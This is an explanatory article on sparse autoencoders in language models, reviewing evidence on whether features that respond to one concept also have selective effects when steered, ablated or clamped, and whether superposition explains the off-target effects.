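# Do sparse-autoencoder features that respond to one concept also have a single causal effect?

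## What dictionary features are and what "monosemantic" claims about them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these entries features, or sometimes latents, and give many of them short labels such as "Arabic script" or "errors in code". A feature is monosemantic ("having a single meaning") if it responds to only one concept.

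People want monosemantic features for at least two purposes, both listed in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023): monitoring when a particular feature is active in a network, and changing the network's behaviour predictably by changing the feature's value. Monitoring only requires that the feature be active at the right times. Changing behaviour predictably also requires that the feature have the right effects on the rest of the model, and few other effects.

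### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the layers share one such vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Each layer also contains a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which has its own activation vector. The entries of that vector are the MLP's neurons.

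Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so neurons often don't work well as units for explaining a network. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model they studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

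One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. If concept $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation vector is the sum of the terms $x_i w_i$. A space with $D$ dimensions can hold only $D$ directions at exact right angles, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, the concepts interfere with each other. For example, if two unit-length directions have a dot product of 0.1 and the first concept is present at strength 10, a measurement along the second direction gives 1 even though the second concept is absent.

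Interference between concepts is more tolerable when the concepts are sparse, because concepts that seldom occur together seldom disturb each other, and a nonlinear function can filter out small false readings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrates this with tiny networks trained to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more of them, at oblique angles. The paper calls it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

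Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain why with a small calculation. Suppose four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs A, B, C and D each call for a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next token perfectly on A and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss. So they left the language model unchanged and looked for a better set of units in a separate step.

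### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The sparsity that allows superposition also offers a way to undo it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), published shortly before the Anthropic paper, argues that if only a few of the network's features are active at any moment, one should be able to recover them by searching for a set of directions such that every activation vector can be rebuilt from just a few of them. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE solves it approximately with little compute.

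An SAE has two layers. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector, $e_i$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and $b$ another learned offset. Training adjusts all these quantities to minimise

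$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big].$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses, penalises activity and so pushes most features to zero on any given token. This is the version in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), in which Anthropic extended the method from a one-layer model to the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match. Many later SAEs use a different nonlinearity but keep the same two-layer form.

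Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron MLP layer, and focused on one with 4,096 features. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest is reconstruction error, which no feature explains.

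A feature consists of two separate vectors that are trained together. The encoder vector $e_i$ determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction $d_i$ is what the feature contributes to the activation vector. The texts on which a feature fires are therefore direct evidence only about the encoder.

The training objective contains no term for the language model's output. The reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty both depend only on $x$, so replacing every later layer of the model with random numbers would not change the SAE's loss on the same activation vectors. Because a feature's downstream effects played no part in training, Bricken and colleagues used them as an independent check on the feature. For the same reason, nothing in training pushes a feature towards having a single effect.

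### Two senses of "monosemantic"

Elhage and colleagues used "monosemantic" for neurons that respond to a single feature of the input, so in their sense the word describes activation. A dictionary feature is monosemantic in activation if it is active only on inputs that involve one concept, and monosemantic in effect if intervening on it changes only one concept in the model's later computation or output.

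A feature can be monosemantic in activation but not in effect. For example, a hypothetical feature might be active on every passage about lighthouses and on no other text. A researcher adds its decoder direction $d_i$ to the activation vector while the model answers a question about pensions. The answer begins to mention lighthouses, as intended, but it also shifts into the past tense, and the model becomes more likely to continue in French. No amount of lighthouse text would have revealed these side effects, because they depend on how the rest of the model processes $d_i$. Conversely, a feature could fire on many unrelated inputs and have a single effect.

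Either standard depends on what counts as one concept. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, a "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to two features in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. If steering the lighthouse feature also makes the model produce text about ships and fog, those are arguably part of the same concept, but if it also produces French, that is harder to count as part of it.

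The early papers considered features' effects as well as when they activate. Bricken and colleagues' conditions for a useful decomposition include that a person can interpret when each feature is active, and can interpret its downstream effects in a way that is consistent with that first interpretation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes in an appendix that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something "and then have no function". *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) concludes that a causal claim about a feature requires intervening on it and measuring what changes in the model.

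### Ways of testing an effect

Steering means raising a feature's activation, or adding its decoder direction to the activation vector, while the model runs. Clamping is a form of steering that holds the feature's activation at a chosen value, whatever the encoder computes. Ablation means setting an active feature to zero during a run to find out what the model was using it for.

All of these move the activation vector along one line. Templeton and colleagues split the vector into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, change feature $i$ to a value $c$ in the reconstruction, and add the error back unchanged. Everything else cancels, so the new vector is

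$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i.$$

Setting $c = 0$ ablates the feature, and setting a large $c$ steers strongly. The encoder affects only the size of the step, which is always in the direction $d_i$.

The logit lens, which requires no intervention, takes a vector from inside the model, applies the model's final normalisation, and multiplies the result by the unembedding as though no layers remained. Applied to a decoder direction, it gives a list of the tokens whose logits the feature would directly raise. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses the top 20 tokens on this list to describe a feature's role. For one feature in layer 22 of Google's Gemma 2 model, the top five are all forms of the word "hair". The method takes little compute because it skips the later layers, but for the same reason it doesn't capture what those layers do with the feature.

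### The original claims and their evidence

Bricken and colleagues claimed that an SAE can extract features "significantly more monosemantic than neurons". They tested this most closely on four features they chose because they were easy to check: Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). For the Arabic feature, they measured specificity, meaning how often the text is Arabic script when the feature is active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% at the feature's weakest activations and 98% above an activation of 5. The feature did less well on sensitivity, meaning how reliably it fires when Arabic script is present. For example, it did not fire on the common prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature fired instead. Its activity had a correlation of 0.74 with a computed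 score for Arabic script.

To study the feature's effects, they relied mainly on logit weights, the one-layer counterpart of the logit lens. They multiplied the feature's direction through the model's remaining weights to see which output tokens it makes more likely. Most tokens had weights near zero, but a small, separate group of Arabic characters and fragments of them had high weights. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and better only at predicting punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. When they held the feature at its maximum after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10, the model's continuation matched the feature's label.

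Beyond the hand-picked cases, the evidence on effects was weaker. One of the paper's own researchers scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, and the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The rubric included agreement with the logit weights. In a larger automated test, Claude used a label written from a feature's activations to judge whether a given token was among those the feature most promotes. It was right 74% of the time, against 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. Labels based on inputs therefore gave some information about outputs, but far from all of it. The test also covered only the tokens a feature raises most, so a feature could pass it and still shift many other tokens by smaller amounts.

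The model also had only one layer. In a one-layer model, a feature acts on the logits almost linearly, so logit weights are a good guide to its effects. Bricken and colleagues noted that their results might therefore be less likely to hold in deeper models.

Templeton and colleagues set out to show for Claude 3 Sonnet that a feature's concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. To test the first claim, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activating examples per feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored well, and weak ones less well. The strongest activations of the best-known feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, are almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on references to other bridges and monuments.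 *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on an internet forum, objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming the feature after its strongest examples therefore gives "a false sense of security". Templeton and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they have the most influence on behaviour.

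Templeton and colleagues tested how features affect behaviour by clamping them. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation made Claude identify itself as the bridge. Clamping the code-error feature to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for correct code, while a large negative value made it ignore a real bug and predict the output the working code would have given. When a feature for addition was clamped on, the model reported that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3. Templeton and colleagues also ablated features that were active at their natural strength. For the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the two features that most affected the likelihood of "sad" relative to "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

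Templeton and colleagues called the steering results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations matched the way the model uses the features. The results are fair evidence that the labelled concept is among a feature's effects, especially because the researchers wrote the labels from activating texts and then intervened where the feature was inactive. But the features and completions were selected, and nobody counted what else changed. Even the famous example, in which the model claims to be a bridge, is ambiguous, because the model changed its account of itself as well as its topic. The researchers noted that they might be misled if the downstream effects of features "diverge from what we might expect given their activation patterns". They had seen no evidence of this by May 2024, but later experiments that steered single features and measured many concepts at once found such divergence.

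## Experiments that steer one feature and measure many concepts

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months after *Scaling Monosemanticity*, gave an early sign that a feature's effects can diverge from the concept it responds to. Researchers chose 29 features from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, steered them one at a time, and ran the same tests on the model each time. Most of the features related to social bias or politics, such as age stereotypes, racism, left-wing ideology or opposition to abortion. Running every test on every feature let the researchers see what a feature did outside its own subject.

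### Off-target effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers first looked for steering strengths that left the model usable. They varied the steering factor, which sets how far they pushed the activation vector along a feature's direction, from −20 to 20, and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. A biomedical exam gave a similar range. The effects described below all occurred between −5 and 5, so a general breakdown of the model does not easily explain them.

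One feature fires on discussions of gender bias. Steering it from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% on BBQ, a question-answering benchmark that covers nine kinds of social bias. The same change raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily fire on text about age bias.

The effect was larger in the model's answers to opinion questions. Over the same range, the feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as its label suggests. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers raised that share by only 3.9 points. The abortion feature does not appear to fire on text about immigration. Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason for the contexts that activate a feature to match its effect on the output.

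A feature can have a broad effect that still fits its label. Steering with two features, one for neutrality and one for presenting multiple perspectives, tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. One would expect a feature labeled "neutrality" to lower bias on many subjects.

The abortion result may partly reflect an association the model makes between abortion and immigration, rather than an impure feature. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) compares steering with plain instructions in the prompt. The model chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time when the prompt told it that it generally opposed abortion, and 16% of the time when the prompt told it that it generally supported abortion rights. This 35-point gap is larger than the one the feature produced. The relation was not smooth, since a prompt for strong support of abortion rights gave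 41%, but it suggests that the model links the two subjects however they are raised. A feature that changed only the model's position on abortion might have to work against an association learned from the training text.

The answer rates are rough estimates from ten sampled responses per question, and the study covered 29 features out of millions. The researchers steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered. More importantly, they did not measure how selectively each feature responds to its labeled concept. Someone who believes that monosemantic features have single effects could therefore argue that the gender feature responded to more than its label covers. Answering that objection requires features whose selectivity has been measured.

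### Four concepts with known labels

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided this problem by generating text whose concepts they controlled. They wrote a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences by choosing at random among permitted words and structures. Each sentence had a label for each of four concepts, with eleven possible values in total: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set had 1,007.

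Concepts tend to co-occur in ordinary text, and an SAE cannot be expected to separate two concepts that always occur together. Mueller and colleagues therefore made some training sets in which they could set the correlation between a pair of values, such as science and positive sentiment, anywhere from 0 to 1.

They ran the sentences through two openly available language models, Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion. On the activations they trained several types of SAE:

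- ReLU SAEs, the basic type with the sparsity penalty described earlier.
- Top-K SAEs, which keep only the *k* most active features on each input (here 128) and set the rest to zero.
- SpADE SAEs, which activate a feature according to how close the activation vector is to a learned point.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the difference between the activation vectors of two sentences that differ in some of their concepts.

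For comparison, the experiments also included linear probes and public SAEs trained on large amounts of natural text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept value in an activation vector.

The features' activations were assessed by finding the single feature that correlated best with each concept value and averaging these correlations. The probes did better than the SAEs, as expected, since probes are given the labels. The SAEs' averages were well below 1, possibly because the features mixed concepts or because each concept was spread over many features.

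To tell these apart, Mueller and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the concepts from the features, and recorded how important feature $i$ was for predicting concept $j$. Call this importance $R_{ij}$. Each feature then gets a disentanglement score:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij}\log R_{ij}$$

The sum is the negative of an entropy, so $D_i$ is close to 1 if the feature helps predict only one concept, and close to 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. The same calculation over features instead of concepts gives each concept a completeness score, which is high if only one feature helps predict that concept.

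Disentanglement was high for every type of SAE but not for the models' original activations. Completeness was low. A probe generally needed about ten features before its accuracy on a concept stopped improving. So most features were close to monosemantic in activation, at least for these four concepts, while each concept was split among several features.

Mueller and colleagues predicted from this that if each feature carries only part of one concept, steering a feature should have few side effects, and any failures should come from moving the intended concept too little.

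### Steering selectivity and independence

For each concept value, they then took the feature whose activation correlated most strongly with that value and held it at five times its highest activation on the training sentences. As in the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments, they added the SAE's reconstruction error back. To measure the effect, they trained a second set of probes on the model's final layer. These probes estimate the log-odds of each concept value, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the value is present to the probability that it is absent.

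Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in the log-odds of value $j$ when one steers the top feature for value $i$. Mueller and colleagues summarise these changes with two ratios:

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_{ij}|} \qquad\qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_{ji}|}$$

In both sums, $j$ runs only over values of the *other* concepts. For example, if $i$ is the science domain, the sums leave out news, fantasy and "other", because making a text more scientific necessarily makes it less like another domain.

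A feature has high selectivity if steering it moves its own concept value much more than it moves any other value. A concept value has high independence if steering the features for other concepts barely changes it. The two measures can differ. Suppose that steering the science feature moves science by 2 and positive sentiment by 1, while steering the positive-sentiment feature moves positive sentiment by 2 and doesn't change science. Considering only these two values, the science feature has a selectivity of 2, and the sentiment feature is perfectly selective. But positive sentiment has an independence of only 2, because the science feature also moves it, while science is perfectly independent.

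The table gives the mean selectivity for each setting, with the best single feature in brackets. The correlation column shows how strongly the chosen pair of concept values co-occurred in the SAE's training text.

| SAE type | Correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
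| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering raised the intended concept in each case. But in all twelve settings, the off-target changes added up, on average, to more than the change in the target. Mueller and colleagues had predicted the opposite from the activation scores. Independence was also low, with means from 0.23 to 0.76.

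A feature for the science domain has seven off-target values: two for voice, two for tense and three for sentiment. If its selectivity is 0.25, the seven off-target changes add up to four times the change in science, so they average about 0.57 times the intended change. A feature that moved all eight values equally would score 1/7, or about 0.14, so 0.25 is only slightly better than no preference for science. If a domain feature had the best score in the table, 1.29, its off-target changes would average about 0.11 times the intended change.

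The ratio is also stricter than it looks. A shift towards the past tense is also a shift away from the present tense, so the sum counts it twice, while the change in the target is counted only once. A science feature that moved voice and tense as much as it moved science, and did not affect sentiment, would also score 0.25. That is still poor selectivity, but with two unwanted effects rather than seven. Each additional concept in the test adds to the denominator, so a selectivity from this test cannot be compared directly with one from a test of forty concepts.

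Selectivity depended considerably on the type of SAE, and Top-K SAEs were more selective than ReLU SAEs in all four matched comparisons. One reason may be that the ReLU SAEs were hardly sparse. In Pythia-70M, about 45% of their features were active at once, compared with 2.4% for Top-K, so it is doubtful whether they represent the dictionaries people usually steer with. Sparsity can't fully explain the difference, however, because the SSAEs were even sparser and scored only 0.29 in one of their Pythia settings.

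The features that correlate best with a concept may also be the wrong ones to steer. Arad and colleagues found that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost never the ones that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues point out that, if this is true, the purity of the input-detecting features may have no bearing on how selectively one can steer.

### Additive effects are not separate effects

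One possible cause of side effects is that features interact, so that the effect of one depends on whether another is active. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering features in pairs. If two features $i$ and $j$ don't interact, the effect of steering both at once on some concept value should equal the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta(i \text{ and } j) = \Delta(i) + \Delta(j)$$

One experiment steered the top feature for a target value, either the science domain or positive sentiment, together with a feature for an unrelated concept, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. It compared the measured change in the target's log-odds with the change predicted by adding the two features' separate effects. The $R^2$ between prediction and measurement, where 1 is perfect prediction, was between 0.98 and 1.00 in every setting, including those where the two concepts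 had a correlation of 0.9 in the training text.

Mueller and colleagues call two features disjoint if neither alters the effect of the other, and they distinguish this from independence. Suppose that steering the science feature alone raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 0.6, steering the sentiment feature alone raises them by 1.0, and steering both raises them by 1.6. The features are disjoint because their effects add, but they are not independent because the science feature still changes sentiment. Nearly all the pairs were disjoint, and few of the features were selective.

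This finding rules out interaction between features as the main reason for the side effects in this experiment. It also means that researchers can't establish that two mechanisms are independent by showing that they don't interact. Additivity has some practical use for steering, because one could measure each feature's side effects separately and add them to estimate the result of any combination.

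Mueller and colleagues also conclude that the features "operate over disjoint subspaces", meaning separate parts of the activation space. But if the layers after the steered one responded approximately linearly, the effects of any two features would add up in the additivity test even if their decoder directions pointed almost the same way. The high $R^2$ is therefore evidence that the model's response is close to linear, but only weak evidence that the features occupy separate subspaces. This matters because overlap between directions is one of the main candidate explanations for the side effects.

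The experiment has other limits. It covered only four concepts, so a feature that looks pure among them may still respond to dozens of others that nobody labelled. The SAEs in the table were trained on a narrow range of artificial sentences, although in the activation tests they did about as well as the public SAEs trained on natural text. The probes are also an indirect measure, since a probe may register a move towards the past tense while the model goes on to write the same words, and steering may push the final layer into regions where the probe had no training examples. Finally, Mueller and colleagues measured selectivity at a single large dose, five times the feature's highest activation on the training text, and the dose may account for some of the spillover. The pair tests used smaller doses, but they measured additivity rather than selectivity.

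Even so, the experiment answers the objection that Anthropic's result left open. The researchers knew the concepts, verified that each feature was specific to one, and still found effects on several.

### Evidence that purer activation helps

How purely a feature responds to one concept has some bearing on its effects. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features with the original units (neurons) of the same models and found that the features allow more precise control if the intervention is done in the right way.

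They worked with Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, public SAEs for each, and five datasets of text with class labels. AG News, for example, sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science, and another dataset labels words by part of speech. To measure purity, they didn't ask just whether a unit is active on several classes. A unit might be active on both sports and business articles, but weakly on one and strongly on the other, and its activation would still tell the two apart. They therefore compared the whole distribution of a unit's activations on each class. With $k$ classes, where $f_i$ is the distribution for class $i$, $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions and $H$ is entropy, a unit's separability is

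$$\sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every class and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. Averaged over a layer of Gemma-2-2B, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 for neurons, depending on the dataset. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.65 for the features of an SAE with 16,000 features, and from 0.45 to 0.71 for one with 65,000. A high score is a weaker property than being monosemantic in activation, because a feature can score high while responding to all the classes at different strengths.

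Next, Fereidouni and colleagues tried to erase one class at a time from the model's activations. They measured precision as the drop in the model's accuracy on the target class minus the average drop on the other classes, so an ideal erasure scores high and one that lowers accuracy equally on every class scores 0.

They compared several ways of doing this. The crudest, full masking, sets the units that respond most to the target class to zero. Their own method, which they call attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), reduces each activation according to how typical it is of the target class. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that an activation of size $x$ comes from a text of the target class, APP replaces $x$ with

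$$\tilde{x} = (1 - \pi(x))\,x$$

as long as $x$ lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the unit's mean for that class, and otherwise leaves it alone. An activation that points to the target with 90% probability thus shrinks to a tenth of its size, while one that is equally likely under four classes loses only a quarter.

APP erased concepts more precisely with SAE features than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Both exceptions came from the part-of-speech data and one of the smaller SAEs. Some of the differences were large. On AG News, precision went from 0.35 with neurons to 0.60 with a 65,000-feature SAE, and on a dataset of named entities it went from 0.08 to 0.51. AURA, another partial method, did better with SAE features in all 40 comparisons.

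Under full masking, the advantage disappeared. The SAE features did better in only 19 of 40 comparisons, and on the part-of-speech data the precision of masking them was exactly 0. The features were as separable as before, so purity alone was not enough to make an intervention precise.

Across both models and all datasets, separability correlated at 0.77 with the average precision of the partial methods and at 0.66 with that of full masking. These correlations pool SAE features with neurons, so they may partly reflect the fact that SAEs score higher on both measures. But the pattern also appears within the 65,000-feature SAE mentioned above, where the five datasets rank in the same order by separability as by the precision of APP, except for one swapped pair. Even there, some datasets may have classes that are easier to tell apart, which would raise both separability and precision.

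These results are compatible with the low selectivity that Mueller and colleagues found, because the two teams tested different things. Fereidouni and colleagues intervened on many units at once, and a group of features may control a concept well even if each feature has side effects. Their off-target classes were also the other classes in the same dataset, such as business articles when the target is sports, whereas Mueller and colleagues deliberately left such alternatives out of their sums. Erasing "sports" could therefore shift the text's tense or sentiment without lowering the precision score, although the shift might show up as a loss of general fluency, which Fereidouni and colleagues measured separately and found to be smallest with APP. APP also has access to the activation distributions of the classes it is supposed to spare, so some of its precision comes from the labels and not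 from the features.

### Interpretability scores and steering across 90 dictionaries

If purity helped reliably, dictionaries with more interpretable features should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* on 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They varied the type of SAE and its sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

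Their interpretability score depends only on activation. A language model writes a label for a feature from example texts, then uses the label to predict which new texts activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions. To measure steering, they sampled 100 features per SAE and steered the model with each one while it answered ordinary instructions. They chose the best of six strengths on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

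The link between the interpretability and steering scores was positive but weak. Wang and colleagues measured it with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of items, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if they always disagree. Over all 90 SAEs, $\tau$ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The comparison is cleanest within each model, where $\tau$ was 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.31 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.46 for Qwen.

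$\tau$ seemed to depend heavily on sparsity. It was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features, and declined as the SAEs became denser, to slightly below zero at 520 and 820 active features. Since people mostly want sparse SAEs, the link may be stronger in practice than the overall figure suggests. But each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs, from three different models, and only the sparsest of the six levels gave a result clearly distinguishable from chance.

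The steering score penalises steering that breaks the model's fluency or makes it ignore the instruction, which catches the worst side effects. But it does not measure selectivity, because an answer that mentions the right concept and also drifts into the past tense would lose no points. The comparison is also between whole dictionaries, so it does not show whether, within one dictionary, the features that respond more exclusively to one concept also have more selective effects.

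Wang and colleagues suspected that the link was weak because many features barely steer the model. They amplified each feature, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and kept the features with the largest changes in either direction. Selecting features this way raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B. They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the method of Arad and colleagues, which selects features by their effect on the output, but the mean scores they list for the three models give an improvement closer to 30%.

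They then compared each SAE's interpretability with its gain from selection, the percentage by which its steering score improves on its starting score, and found no link ($\tau$ = −0.069, with a confidence interval that includes zero). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the features that steer best, and that interpretability may even be a disadvantage there. The data do not support so strong a claim, because if interpretability is weakly related to the starting scores and unrelated to the percentage gain, it should still be weakly related to the final scores. The result does show that a feature's label is little help in finding the features that steer well, whereas directly measuring the feature's effect on the output helps a good deal.

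## Superposition as an explanation of off-target effects

Interactions between features don't explain the side effects that Mueller and colleagues measured, so steering a single feature must already produce them. Superposition could explain this, because feature directions overlap slightly and pushing the activation vector along one of them also moves it a little along many others.

### How a push leaks into unrelated outputs

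Steering changes the residual stream, which every later part of the model shares. A downstream reader is any later part that takes a feature as input, such as a feature in a later layer or the logit of an output token. The reader doesn't receive the steered feature as a separate signal. It takes the dot product of the whole activation vector with a direction $r$ of its own. Adding $c\,d_i$ to the activation vector therefore changes the reader's input by

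$$c\,(d_i \cdot r).$$

If $d_i$ and $r$ are at right angles, the change is zero. If they overlap slightly, the reader receives a small part of the push, even if its concept is unrelated to the steered one. This can happen even when the SAE has found exactly the right direction and the feature responds to only one concept, because the effect depends on the readers' directions.

Random directions give a first estimate of how much feature directions overlap. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $D$ dimensions averages zero and is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$ in size. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a typical overlap is 1/48, or about 0.02. The largest of $n$ such overlaps is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n / D}$, or about 0.1 for 65,000 directions.

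Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activation vectors from known features to test SAEs. With 16,384 nearly random directions in 768 dimensions, a feature's largest overlap with any other was about 0.15 on average, close to the 0.16 that this formula gives. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need about a billion features to be equally crowded.

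Suppose a researcher steers a feature to an activation of 20 and all directions have unit length. The input to a typical unrelated reader changes by 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, and the input to the most affected of 65,000 readers changes by about 2. If a reader responds only when its input exceeds 5, neither change is enough to activate it, but steering several times more strongly could be.

A model in superposition already has to tolerate leaks of this size. If 100 unrelated features are active at a strength of 5, and each contributes about 0.1 to a given reader with a random sign, the total is typically about 1 in magnitude. A threshold that filters out this background will usually also filter out an extra 0.4.

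Output tokens have no activation threshold, so even a small leak can change their probabilities. If we ignore the model's final normalisation and the other logits stay the same, an increase of 0.4 in a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 1.5. This would raise a probability of 10% to about 14%, but would make no practical difference to a token with a probability of one in a million. Whether a leak is visible in a given text can therefore depend on which tokens are already plausible.

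These leaks look too small to account for the side effects Mueller and colleagues measured. Suppose the science feature's direction matched the science reader's exactly and overlapped by 0.02 with the reader for each of the seven off-target values. Its selectivity would be 1/(7 × 0.02), or about 7, whereas the ReLU SAEs in Gemma-2-2B scored between 0.25 and 0.29.

The gap narrows if the feature is only weakly aligned with its own concept, which is plausible because each concept was split among several features. If its overlap with the science reader were 0.1, selectivity would fall to 0.1/(7 × 0.02), or about 0.7, close to the 0.45 and 0.67 of the Top-K SAEs in the same model. So random overlap could produce poor selectivity, but only if the intended effect is weak.

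### Real dictionaries are more crowded than random ones

Learned decoder directions overlap much more than random ones. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap for features related to refusal, where a model declines to answer a request. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averaged 0.39 in an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.55 in one with about 65,000. Random directions would give about 0.1 in both cases.

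With an overlap of 0.55, a push of 20 moves the activation by 11 along the neighbouring direction, well beyond the threshold in the example. The average overlap with the 50 nearest neighbours in the larger SAE was 0.32, so the same push would move the activation by about 6 on average along those directions.

Refusal features may be unusually crowded, because the researchers chose them for responding to the same kind of text. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses a broader sample of 300 features from each of four dictionaries, drawn without regard to subject. The mean overlap with the nearest neighbours was 0.18 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.39 in GPT-2-small, an older and smaller model. Even the lower figure is well above the random estimate.

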